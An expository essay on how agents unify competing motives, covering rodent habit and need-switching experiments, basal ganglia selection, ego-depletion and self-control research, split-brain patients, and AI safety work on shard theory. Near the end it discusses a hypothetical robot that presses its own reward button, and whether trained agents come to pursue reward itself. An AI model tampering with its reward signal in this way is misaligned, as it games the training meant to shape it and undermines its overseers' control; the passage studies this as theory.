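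Repetition alone did not produce habits. Rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, and in only half of the tones, were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. Rats that could press freely throughout a session had formed habits after about 360 rewarded presses. In another experiment, rats that earned a pellet in every tone formed a habit, while rats that earned one in only half of the tones did not, although both groups had the same number of rewarded presses. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to an action once its reward becomes predictable, but Manusky and colleagues cite the unpredictable timing of their rewards as a reason habits formed. The two ideas may be compatible, because a mouse that can't tell which press will bring a reward may still find that every session brings some.

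If the devaluation is incomplete and the animal still partly wants the food, its pressing will look like habit when it isn't. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn about this mistake in research on people. Manusky and colleagues guarded against it by checking, in eight other mice, that animals full of one flavour preferred the other. Such habits have been harder to produce in people, and de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*.

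These results refute one theory built on habit alone. The psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect held that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and the response that came before the reward. If rats learned only such links, sickness that had nothing to do with the lever could not change how often they pressed it. The results are consistent with Dewey's theory, because he counted any acquired sensitivity as a habit and thought imagined outcomes played a part in deliberation. But that consistency means little unless he can explain how a remembered outcome, and how much the agent now wants it, affect what the agent does.

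Ainslie's account has the opposite problem. In his market, behaviours compete on expected reward, which fits the moderately trained rats well. The overtrained mice are harder to explain, because they kept pressing for a drink they had already had enough of, and in the second test pressing lost them free drinks. Ainslie could reply that a well-practised movement is slightly rewarding in itself, but he would need separate evidence that this reward is large enough to outweigh the lost drinks.

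If an animal has two ways of controlling the same movement, something must determine which one operates. Some computational theories include an "arbitrator" that compares the two systems, for example by how accurate each one's predictions have been, and gives control to the better one. The arbitrator resembles a central chooser, but it selects between two methods of choosing an action and doesn't determine whether hunger should prevail over thirst. Bouton's account has no arbitrator. Instead, the surroundings activate the habit, and the active habit suppresses the alternative. He thinks it is still unclear whether the arbitrator models can explain why a change of chamber matters so much.

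### Hungry and thirsty mice

Aristotle wondered whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, would stay where he was. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, put mice in this position hundreds of times. A device held the mouse's head still in front of two spouts at equal distances from its mouth, one for water and one for liquid food. The experimenters salted the food so that it would do little to relieve thirst. One smell meant that both were available, and another meant that neither was. The mouse got a small drop from whichever spout it licked first, and the trial ended. The mice began hungry and thirsty and continued until they had had enough of both food and water.

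In 22 sessions recorded from 15 mice, Richman and colleagues found that the animals chose the same thing many times in a row, then suddenly switched and stayed with the other for a while. The lengths of the runs fitted a process with about a 6 per cent chance of switching at each choice, which gives an average run of around 16 choices. The number of drops a mouse collected in one run did not predict how long the next would last. The choices matched none of the three simple strategies tested: satisfying one need completely before turning to the other, attending to the greater need until the two were equal and then alternating regularly, or choosing at random each time.

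The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water, but its previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. When the needs were roughly balanced, it repeated its previous choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Richman and colleagues measured thirst at each moment by how much more water the mouse would drink before it stopped, and hunger by how much more food it would eat. This is sensible because a mouse can't report its thirst, but it means that "balanced" describes the mouse's later behaviour rather than an independent measurement of its body.

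In a few mice, the researchers also created thirst directly by using light to switch on neurons that normally respond when the blood becomes too salty. Mice that were hungry but not thirsty then often abandoned food for water, and kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. The stronger drive made a switch more likely but didn't guarantee it, since the same mouse kept eating during other bursts of stimulation.

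In seven mice, Richman and colleagues recorded from many hundreds of neurons at once, using four thin probes that passed through regions from the frontal cortex to the midbrain. They looked at the second before each smell, when the mouse couldn't know whether a choice was coming. About 20 per cent of the neurons, spread over many regions, already carried information about what the mouse would choose next. The midbrain and the hypothalamus, which helps to regulate hunger and thirst, carried more of this information than the cortex. The neurons' combined activity predicted the next choice with high accuracy, and did so equally well whether or not the previous trial had brought a reward. Small body movements also predicted the choice, but less reliably than the neurons did.

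#### A state that drifts over a landscape

To explain the runs and the switches, Richman and colleagues borrowed an equation from the physics of particles that water molecules jostle about. In outline it is

dx = −g ∇U(x; H, T) dt + σ dW

Here x is the current state of the brain's need-related activity, pictured as a point on a map, and U is the height of the ground at each point. H is hunger and T is thirst. The first term moves the point downhill, and the second, dW, pushes it randomly at every instant. The constants g and σ set how strongly the slope and the noise affect the movement.

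The landscape has a hollow for food and another for water. Hunger deepens the food hollow, and thirst deepens the water hollow. When the mouse smells the cue that both are available, it takes food if the point lies in the food region and water if it lies in the water region. The point usually moves around inside one hollow, so the mouse repeats its choice. Occasionally a series of pushes carries the point over the ridge, and it quickly slides down into the other hollow. As the mouse eats, the food hollow gets shallower and the point can escape more easily. With too much noise the mouse would keep switching between food and water, and with too little it would stick with one long after it should have switched.

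A donkey with this kind of brain would not starve between hay and water, because its brain state would already favor one of them when it saw them. If the state were exactly balanced, the next random fluctuation would tip it toward one.

The model has only three adjustable numbers, the two constants and a weight for hunger and thirst relative to other needs. Richman and colleagues fitted them to the mice's choices, so it is not very surprising that simulated mice repeated themselves about as often as real ones. Other agreements are stronger evidence for the model. If the state drifts, a mouse that waits longer between choices should be more likely to switch even though its needs haven't changed. The real mice were, though the fit was only moderate. The recorded activity should also predict the next choice poorly just before a switch, when the state is near the ridge, and it did. When the researchers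 switched on the thirst neurons while there were no spouts to lick, the brain activity moved toward its water pattern on average, but not every time, and the effect faded slowly afterwards. This last test used only two mice.

The model resembles the vector model that Katsafanas finds in Nietzsche, in which a decision is one force among others. Unlike a simple sum of forces, though, the landscape can produce different choices from the same hunger and thirst, depending on which hollow the state is already in. As a result, the mouse doesn't reconsider whether to seek food or water at every drop, which is something Bratman values in plans. But the mouse has no reason for sticking to its run, and it could not defend the run against a stray push as Joan can defend her resolution.

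So mice can have unity of action under two strong drives without anything that ranks the drives. But the choice was very simple, because the mice needed both food and water and could have one after the other. Moving from food to water is not inconsistent, so the experiment does not test whether a mouse's values are consistent over time. The experiments on commitment in pigeons and bundled choices in rats came closer to testing that. None of these recordings could show that an animal endorses the desire it acts on, either. Frankfurt regarded all animals as wantons, which do not care which of their desires moves them, and a wanton's brain could produce the same recordings.

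No recorded region appeared to control the switches. Richman and colleagues also tested a version of the model in which an outside signal forces each switch, and it did not match the brain activity recorded around switches. They acknowledge that their probes sampled a small fraction of the brain and could have missed a controller. Their model also does not explain what sets the amount of noise, and an agent that could adjust its own noise would have some control over how easily it switched.

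### Does a selecting circuit count as a central chooser?

The best candidate for a controller is the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum. On the standard account, cells at the output of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the brain's movement centres. One pathway from the striatum silences the output cells for a particular action, which releases that action. An opposing pathway strengthens the inhibition. An animal acts when one action is released clearly more strongly than its rivals.

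In 1999, Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney gave an engineering argument for a central switch. If each of n competing systems had to inhibit all the others directly, the brain would need n(n − 1) connections. If each system sends a bid to a central switch and receives a signal back, 2n are enough. For 20 systems, that is 40 connections instead of 380. Adding a 21st system would take 40 more connections in the direct arrangement and two in the central one.

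Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning*, describe a computer model of how the two pathways could learn. One pathway comes to emphasise the good outcomes that have followed each action, and the other the bad outcomes. In simplified form, the case for action a is

Act(a) = β<sub>G</sub> G(a) − β<sub>N</sub> N(a)

where G(a) and N(a) are what the two pathways have learned, and the chemical messenger dopamine sets the weights β<sub>G</sub> and β<sub>N</sub>. Suppose that one action has G = 3 and N = 2, and a safer one has G = 2 and N = 0.5. If both weights are 1, the first scores 1 and the second 1.5, so the safer action wins. If dopamine doubles the weight on good outcomes and halves the weight on bad ones, the scores are 5 and 3.75, and the riskier action wins. In the model, dopamine strengthens whichever pathway is better suited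 to the surroundings. The simulated learners did better than rival models, especially where rewards were rare and there were many possible actions. This is evidence that the design would work well, and the model also reproduces some patterns of risky choice in several species, but a simulation can't show that real brains use it.

In *Reward activity in ventral pallidum tracks satiety-sensitive preference and drives choice behavior*, Ottenheimer, Wang and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum of rats, a region closely connected with the striatum. The rats began each session thirsty and preferred water to sugar solution, then came to prefer the sugar solution as their thirst faded. The activity of most of the recorded neurons closely followed this change. So an animal's current needs have probably already changed what each action is worth by the time actions compete.

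This is a central chooser in a limited sense. It is anatomically separate from hunger and thirst, and it determines what the animal does. But everything it compares comes from the drives, the senses and past rewards, and without them it would have no basis for favoring one action over another. Explaining how it combines these inputs doesn't require a second chooser inside it, so it avoids the infinite regress that threatens the idea of a literal inner person.

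The dopamine weights complicate this a little, since changing them can reverse the result while the drives stay the same. This somewhat resembles the way Velleman's agent adds weight to the side with the better reasons, but dopamine in the model changes the weight on good or bad outcomes for every action alike. A defender of the governing standpoint will probably say that the circuit only carries out a choice the person made in some other way. That is possible for Joan, but there is no evidence that a mouse makes any such earlier choice, and the circuit seems to be enough without one.

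Whether selection happens in one place is therefore a separate question from whether there is a chooser. A brain could send every conflict through one switch that has no preferences, and a standpoint like Korsgaard's need not have a particular location. The silencing experiment suggests that the basal ganglia do not make every choice as a single unit. When the dorsolateral striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia, was silenced, overtrained mice could still press the lever and did so more sensibly.

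### A map of decisions across the mouse brain

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, set out to record activity almost everywhere in the brain during one kind of decision. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) report that twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task and inserted 699 probes, which covered 279 brain areas. The probes recorded 621,733 units, some of which combined the signals of several neurons. Of these units, 75,708 passed strict tests for being single, well-separated neurons.

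In each trial a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn got the mouse water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a wait. The patch was sometimes faint and sometimes invisible, but for stretches of trials it was on one side 80 per cent of the time, so a mouse could use recent experience to guess. The mice chose correctly on about 81 per cent of all trials and about 59 per cent of those in which the patch was invisible.

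In the tenth of a second before the wheel began to move, about 4 per cent of neurons carried information about which way the mouse would turn it, after accounting for what the mouse had seen and which side the patch was currently more likely to appear on. These neurons were in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. The strongest signals tended to be in the midbrain and hindbrain, which people often think merely carry out commands from the cortex. Only 0.5 per cent of neurons responded to which side the patch was on. Meshulam and colleagues could read the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 regions they analysed, and could tell from nearly every region whether the mouse had just received water, though much of that signal may have come from licking.

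The 4 per cent and the 20 per cent in the hungry and thirsty mice are measures of different kinds of brain activity, so the first does not correct the second. Richman and colleagues measured a slow state that was present before any choice was offered, while Meshulam and colleagues measured a brief signal just before a movement. The mice at the wheel also wanted only one thing, water, and had to work out how to get it. The map is therefore evidence about how a brain settles on one movement, and only indirectly about how it reconciles several drives.

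Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems serve a given behaviour. This is evidence against a chooser confined to one part of the brain, but it doesn't establish that the regions decide jointly. Some of the earliest choice signals appeared almost simultaneously in the thalamus and the cortex before spreading further, and a decision that began in one place and spread quickly could produce much the same pattern. Newer probes may help with the timing. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used two such probes to record from 3,072 channels at once in mice that licked in complicated sequences, and traced where and when decision signals emerged.

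Recordings alone can't show which signals contribute to a decision, because a region may receive signals about a decision without helping to make it. To find out, experimenters have to interfere with the region's activity. Meshulam and colleagues point out that when others silenced regions that seemed from recordings to weigh the evidence for a choice, the animals sometimes went on choosing almost as well as before.

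## Human studies of self-control, habit and divided brains

To study whether people who keep to their plans win their inner struggles or have fewer of them, psychologists can ask people what they wanted during the day and what they did about it. They can seldom silence a region of a person's brain. Aristotle drew a similar distinction between the self-controlled person, who wins such struggles, and the temperate person, who has little to struggle against. If Joan stays sober for a year by overruling her craving at every party, we might naturally think that something in her is strong enough to overrule it. If the craving seldom troubles her, her habits and surroundings may have settled most of the conflict before any party began.

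Much of this research measures self-control with the Brief Self-Control Scale, a questionnaire on which people rate 13 statements, such as "I am good at resisting temptation", from 1 to 5. The answers predict behaviour only modestly. *How Does Self-Control Promote Health Behaviors?* (Conner, Wilding and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 50 studies, covering 15,455 people, and found an average correlation of 0.26 between self-control and reaching one's goals. A correlation of that size leaves more than 90 per cent of the differences between people in reaching their goals unexplained.

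### Does willpower run out?

The strength model, which Ainslie criticised for leaving out whatever directs the muscle, predicts that a person who has just resisted one impulse should be worse at resisting the next, because resisting uses up a limited resource. Baumeister and his co-workers named this effect ego depletion in 1998. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* describes the usual experiment. One group starts with a task that demands self-control, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A second group does an easier version. Both groups then do another task that requires self-control, and the experimenters compare their scores.

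Early results looked strong. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their meta-analysis of published experiments found an effect of d = 0.62. Here d is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. At 0.62, the average person in the depleted group does worse than about 73 per cent of the comparison group; with no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. But small experiments that find nothing often go unpublished. When another team corrected for this, the effect nearly disappeared, and according to *Cognitive Reserve?* one correction method reversed its direction.

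Several groups of laboratories then repeated the experiment, setting their methods and analyses in advance. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found d = 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs objected to the choice of task. In a reply quoted in Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory*, they said they had agreed to it under time pressure and never considered it a definitive test. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) used different tasks in 12 laboratories with 1,775 people. It found a small but statistically significant effect of 0.10, which rose to 0.16 without participants who might have been responding at random.

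Vohs herself led the largest project, reported in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). It included 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, each of which used one of two procedures. The effect size was 0.06 and not significant. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of around 0.3. The effect seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue, but this finding was exploratory. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the project did not settle whether ego depletion exists. A null result counts against the model only if the first task taxed self-control. But since the model predicts a clear effect from a few minutes' effort, its proponents should be able to name a task that reliably produces one.

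So the strength model has lost most of its experimental support. People might still resist temptation by effort, because the capacity to do so could exist without running down in a laboratory session. The replications also weaken some evidence for the habit view. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) found in four experiments that people with low willpower fell back on their habits, both good and bad, and a fifth study found a similar pattern using a self-control questionnaire. This is plausible, since habits can start without deliberation. But if a short task barely depletes anyone, it is unclear what such tasks changed in the participants.

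### Weaker conflicts

In a 2012 study, about two hundred adults reported their desires during the day, how much each desire conflicted with their goals, and whether they tried to resist it. People with more self-control reported fewer attempts to resist, which is surprising if self-control consists of resisting desires.

Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, pooled four such data sets, with 32,049 reports from 559 people. People with high self-control reported weaker conflicts between their desires and their goals. But when a desire did conflict with a goal, they were not significantly less likely to act on it (the coefficient was −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.10). They were more likely than others to act on desires that conflicted with no goal, such as a wish to stay in bed on a free Sunday (0.24, from 0.10 to 0.39). The link between self-control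 and this selective indulgence was smaller, and not significant, in the two data sets the researchers had not already explored.

These results suggest that disciplined people aren't simply better at resisting desires, but they don't rule out some advantage. Someone who has arranged her life to avoid the easy conflicts will mainly face the ones she couldn't avoid, and resisting those as often as the average person resists hers might take more than average strength. A person may also report little conflict because she has few demanding goals. The desires studied were mostly everyday ones, such as wanting to rest or look at a phone, so the pattern may not extend to an addict's craving.

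Wenzel and colleagues list several possible reasons for the weaker conflicts, including planning, avoiding temptation, habit, and caring more about meaning and productivity than about pleasure. *Don't Mind If I Do* supports a related explanation. People with more self-control felt less averse to eating healthily and to studying, and those who felt less averse did more of both. But in the same study, self-control did not predict how much people exercised.

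### Habit as the explanation

*Effortless inhibition* (Adriaanse, Kroese and colleagues, 2014) was the first study to test directly whether habit explains the benefits of self-control. Students who were trying to eat healthily filled in the self-control scale and a questionnaire on how automatic their snacking was, with items such as "Eating unhealthy snacks is something I do without thinking about it". They then recorded their snacks for seven days. The final sample was 77 people, 92 per cent of them women. Students with more self-control had weaker snacking habits (a correlation of −0.26) and ate fewer calories from unhealthy snacks (−0.30). Students with stronger snacking habits ate more of these calories (0.38).

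Adriaanse and colleagues connected these three facts using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relation between two things runs through a third. Suppose each extra point of self-control goes with one extra point of habit strength and, among people with equal self-control, each extra point of habit strength goes with 45 more minutes of exercise a week. The path through habit then accounts for 1 × 45 = 45 minutes per point of self-control, and any remaining relation is the direct effect. For the students' snacks, the path through habit accounted for about 202 fewer calories over the week per point of self-control, with a wide confidence interval from 39 to 523. Self-control was not significantly related to eating fruit or to the habit of eating it. Adriaanse and colleagues had expected this, because students generally like fruit and so need little self-control to eat it.

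Mediation analysis doesn't establish which thing caused which. A man whose office moves next door to a gym might start going every lunchtime, form a habit, and then begin to think of himself as disciplined. In a survey of many such people, self-control, habit and exercise would rise together, and mediation analysis could appear to show a path from self-control through habit to exercise, although the habit came first.

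The imaginary figures above are close to real ones. Gillebaart and Adriaanse (2017), in *Self-control Predicts Exercise Behavior by Force of Habit*, surveyed 134 gym members and estimated that each extra point of self-control was associated, through habit, with about 46 more minutes of exercise a week (interval 25 to 76). FORRT's *Effortless inhibition*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as a successful replication. The result is encouraging, but it came from two of the original researchers and concerned a different behaviour from the original study. The gym members also reported exercise they had already done, so the supposed cause was measured after its effect. Gillebaart and Adriaanse acknowledge this and the limits of mediation analysis.

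The broadest evidence comes from Galla and Duckworth (2015), who report six studies with 2,274 people. In the first, adults with more self-control said that they exercised, ate healthy snacks and kept steady sleep times more regularly, and that doing so took less effort. Their habits statistically accounted for part of this difference. Another study followed teenagers who attended a five-day meditation retreat. Those with more self-control beforehand had stronger meditation habits three months later, and teenagers with stronger habits were more satisfied that they had met their goals. In the largest study, of 918 high school seniors, self-control predicted homework habits, which predicted completed homework and, through it, better grades and a greater chance of staying in college for the first year.

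The retreat study is the most useful of these for working out causes because Galla and Duckworth measured self-control first. The grades and college records also avoid relying on students' accounts of their own success. But Galla and Duckworth also tested the opposite path, from habit to self-control to good results, in the five studies where they could. In most cases the data supported that path too. They suggest that people who lose their routines, for example by moving house or having a baby, may find self-control harder. Aristotle would have expected the influence to run both ways, as he thought it did between abstaining and temperance.

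Newer data from China are consistent with this but don't establish the causes. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How autonomous motivation predicts college students' academic performance*, matched 796 students' questionnaires with their actual marks. Marks correlated more closely with study habits (0.23) than with self-control (0.11), though the table reporting these correlations lists 950 students. Self-control helped explain motivated students' better marks only in combination with study habits.

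One item on the Brief Self-Control Scale is "I have a hard time breaking bad habits", so a study that relates this scale to habits is partly relating habits to themselves. Gillebaart (2018), in *The 'Operational' Definition of Self-Control*, proposes that self-control should include everything people do to bring their behaviour into line with a goal, such as habitually avoiding the sweets aisle in a supermarket. This definition is reasonable, but it makes habit part of self-control from the start, so finding that self-control involves habit is no longer a discovery. The question is then how much habit contributes compared with other things.

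### Five routes from self-control to healthy behaviour

Conner and colleagues provide the best comparison so far. They asked people online about eight behaviours: eating fruit and vegetables, exercising, flossing, eating a low-fat diet, and avoiding unhealthy snacks, excess alcohol, long periods of sitting and too much red meat. Three months later, 633 of them reported what they had done. The researchers used these answers to test five ways self-control might matter.

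| Route | What self-control might do | What Conner and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | Make healthy acts seem more pleasant, useful and feasible, and so strengthen intentions | People with more self-control held these views more strongly and had stronger intentions |
| Prioritisation | Change which considerations shape an intention | Usefulness counted for more at high self-control (0.262) than at low (0.185) |
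| Habituation | Build helpful habits | Habit carried part of the relation between self-control and behaviour (0.126 when tested alone) |
| Translation | Help people act on their intentions | Intentions predicted behaviour better at high self-control (0.228) than at low (0.132) |
| Inhibition | Weaken the pull of habit and enjoyment | Habit predicted behaviour less well at high self-control (0.019) than at low (0.030) |

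The figures come from different scales, so they are comparable only within a row. A single analysis by Conner and colleagues gives a fairer comparison because it includes habits, intentions and people's confidence that they could act. In that analysis, habit's share fell from 0.126 to 0.037, while confidence accounted for 0.030 and intentions for 0.127, more than three times as much as habit. Habits and intentions were closely correlated (0.667), so no statistical method can cleanly separate their contributions. Even so, the result counts against the view that good habits fully explain self-control.

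People with more self-control had stronger healthy habits, yet their past routines predicted their later behaviour less well. Perhaps they could inhibit a routine when it no longer suited their plans. But the study measured how well habit predicted behaviour, not whether people stopped themselves from acting. The same pattern could appear if disciplined people changed their routines for some other reason.

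A larger problem is that the study may not have measured habit. Conner and colleagues calculated a habit score by multiplying how often people did something by how consistently they did it at the same time and place. Someone who has to make an effort each time she flosses would still get the highest possible score if she flossed twice a day, always at the same times and in the same place. The habit score correlated 0.842 with how often people had done the behaviour in the past, and the findings stayed the same when Conner and colleagues used past behaviour instead. The habit route may therefore mean only that people with more self-control had already been doing these things and carried on. People also reported their own behaviour, and someone who likes to think of herself as disciplined may exaggerate on every questionnaire.

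### Training habits in people

*App-Based Habit Building Reduces Motivational Impairments During Studying* followed students who used an app to build a new study habit, and analysed 2,574 repetitions. As studying became more automatic with repetition, the students felt less torn between it and the other things they wanted to do, although growing to like their subject over the same weeks could also explain this. Self-control did not predict how distracted they felt while studying. Students with more self-control formed the new habit more easily only because they already had stronger study habits, which fits Dewey's claim that people reform themselves by means of the habits they already have.

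The students judged how automatic their own studying had become, but a devaluation test, like those used on rats and mice, measures habit without relying on such judgements. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days kept pressing, much like overtrained rats. De Wit and colleagues later tried five times to produce habits through longer training and failed each time. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues repeated the snack experiment in four laboratories, with a plan fixed in advance, and found no overall effect of training length. An exploratory analysis suggested that extra training made calmer people more habitual, while people under more stress were habitual from the start.

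The earlier experiments may have failed partly because a laboratory visit is too short and too unusual to create a habit. In a 2024 experiment, Rani Gera and colleagues used a smartphone app that people could open at any hour to win rewards. Longer training did make people less sensitive to a reward's loss of value. Other laboratories need to repeat the result, but it suggests that the earlier failures had more to do with the method than with any human inability to form habits.

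Another possibility is that people do form habits in the laboratory but usually override them. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training people to press a different key for each of several symbols, then swapping some of the keys. People who had practised for days pressed the new keys correctly when they had enough time, but often pressed the old ones when they had to respond within a fraction of a second. The old response was apparently ready first, and a slower process replaced it if there was time. This is good evidence that people can inhibit a habit, which questionnaires about self-control can't provide. It doesn't show that the slower process is a central chooser, since it might be another learned response that takes longer to prepare.

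Surroundings matter too, as they did for Bouton's rats. Galla and Duckworth describe an experiment in which people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn than others did in a cinema, but not in a conference room. They also cite a study in which intentions to buy fast food predicted purchases only among people with weak fast-food habits. Joan may therefore need to change where she spends her Friday evenings as well as what she intends to do.

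### Split-brain patients

Nearly all these studies depend on people knowing what moved them. Patients who have had their corpus callosum cut, usually to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading, give us reason to be cautious about assuming this. Korsgaard used such patients to illustrate unity of action.

Each half of the brain receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left half controls speech. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues flashed pictures to one side of a patient's gaze, too briefly for the eyes to move. When a picture of a spoon appeared on the left, a patient would typically say he had seen nothing, while his left hand picked out a spoon by touch from several hidden objects.

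In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. He then chose from a set of cards, picking a chicken with his right hand and a shovel, which went with the snow, with his left. When the researchers asked him why, he didn't say he was guessing, but explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. In other tests, researchers flashed an instruction such as "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere, and the patient would stand up and, when asked why, give an ordinary reason, such as wanting a drink.

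Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that explains whatever the person finds himself doing. If he is right, P.S. claimed as his own an act whose real cause he could not report. An agent's sincere account of why she acted is then weaker evidence of a central chooser than it seems, because a process that only explains actions could produce the same account. However, these patients lacked information that an intact brain would normally have shared between its hemispheres. Their mistakes show that people can explain an act they did not knowingly start, but they do not show that Joan is doing so when she says she refused the wine for her health.

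Some patients' hands also acted against each other, mostly in the weeks after surgery. One hand might unbutton a shirt that the other had just buttoned. These reports concern a small number of people, all with a history of serious brain disease, and the conflicts were usually temporary. Most patients went on to walk, cook and hold conversations so normally that a stranger would notice nothing unusual.

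Researchers still disagree about how divided split-brain patients are. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate whether an object had appeared anywhere in view, and roughly where, equally well by speaking or with either hand. But they could not tell whether two objects on opposite sides were alike. Pinto and colleagues concluded that cutting the corpus callosum had divided the patients' perception but had not created two conscious agents. Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and others replied that each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, and that one hemisphere can pick up cues from movements the other has started. For instance, a slight turn of the head might reveal where an object was.

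In a 2020 paper led by Edward de Haan, researchers from both camps reviewed the evidence together. They agreed that the surgery widely disrupts perception and attention while leaving control of action largely unified, and that the evidence can't yet settle whether consciousness is divided. They disagreed about what keeps action unified. If the hemispheres coordinate through cues from the body, two separate systems can act as one agent without a central chooser. If the unity depends on the deeper brain structures that surgeons leave intact, the patients may still share a selecting circuit like the one proposed in the basal ganglia.

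## Theories of how trained networks combine several motives

If the two halves of a divided brain can work together without a central chooser, the learned tendencies inside a single network might do so too. In 2022 two AI safety researchers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, proposed shard theory, an account of how this could happen in both people and machines that learn from reward. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and that past reward has strengthened.

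### How reward builds shards

David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) gives the example of a baby whose genes have given him some crude reward circuits, including one that responds to sugar. His cortex begins with random connections. By luck he gets a lollipop into his mouth, and the sugar activates the reward circuit. The circuit then strengthens whatever brain activity seems to have led to the reward, which is called credit assignment. This process is rough because the circuit can't recognise a lollipop. Udell suggests that it might strengthen all the brain activity from the last 30 seconds that wasn't already under way before then.

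Some of that activity was useful, such as reaching when a bright red disc came into view, and some was only twitching. Reaching for red discs brings more sugar, which strengthens the reaching again, while the twitches rarely help and gain little. The baby ends up with a tendency to reach only when a red disc appears. Such tendencies can also link up. If crying brings a lollipop close enough to reach for, the reward strengthens the crying as well as the reaching.

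*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives a social example. When a person sees a friend smile, the sight activates the person's reward circuits. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and a friendship shard begins to form. Joan would have a shard like this, along with one for drinking and one for sobriety.

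Meanwhile the brain learns to predict what it will see and hear, and so builds a model of the world that shards can use. A child who at first grabs only the juice in front of him can later go looking for juice in the next room. Once shards are this capable, Udell thinks, we can usefully treat them as players in a negotiation. His example is a student with an offer from a top law school. The career it leads to would pay well, which would serve her other goals, but she fears that the school's environment would feed her egoism. Her other values steer her away from the school while they still outweigh the egoism. In the same way, people who know how rewarding heroin would be can avoid it because they foresee what it would do to everything else they care about.

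Udell also describes a drinker who alternates between binges and carefully avoiding bars. The drinker's other shards keep the drinking shard inactive by keeping him away from alcohol, but the drinking shard takes over when a drink appears, which describes Joan's Friday fairly well.

Shard theory resembles Ainslie's internal market, but behaviours in that market compete on expected reward, while a shard gets its strength from past reward. Shard theory therefore accounts better for the habits of the overtrained mice. However, it has no equivalent of Ainslie's discount curve, so it doesn't predict when Joan's preference will reverse.

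Talk of negotiation also needs care, because a tendency to reach for red discs can't negotiate. Katsafanas's objection to treating Nietzsche's drives as little people applies here too. The law student's choice does not seem to require bargaining. She could picture herself as an egoistic lawyer, dislike the picture for several reasons she learned at different times, and decline the offer. This is Dewey's dramatic rehearsal, with one planner and many learned influences on it. Bargaining would add to this account only if the influences adjusted to one another, for example by settling on a common rule. Udell thinks they do, and that people who test moral principles against their intuitions are looking for a rule that satisfies each shard in the situations where it is active.

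Udell admitted that shard theory does not explain why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, since a reward circuit with no understanding should keep assigning credit as crudely as before. He also thought the theory would probably turn out to be wrong, though he saw no well-supported rival. Turner and others have since looked for shards in a small network that finds cheese in mazes.

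### Does reward become the goal?

Turner argued in 2022 that it is wrong to think of reward as what a trained agent wants. In the simple training rule for reinforcement learning, reward is a number that scales a change to the policy's parameters. The rule does not require the policy to represent that number or pursue it. If the agent did want reward, it would have a single aim, and its unity would need little further explanation.

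Suppose people train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is processing rubbish and bins as it works, so each press strengthens its responses to them. Later the robot might learn that the button changes its future behaviour. If it pressed the button itself, it would train itself to press buttons and would bin less rubbish, so a robot that cares about binning rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner counts an agent as optimising reward only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

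Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Training selects as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward as for pursuing reward itself. If the robot's bin is the only red object in the building, training favours robots that approach red objects as much as it favours robots that want reward.

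Turner's argument was mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly. Other programs learn to predict reward and then search for the action with the highest predicted reward, so they seem much closer to having reward as a goal. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, the writer Gwern Branwen thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

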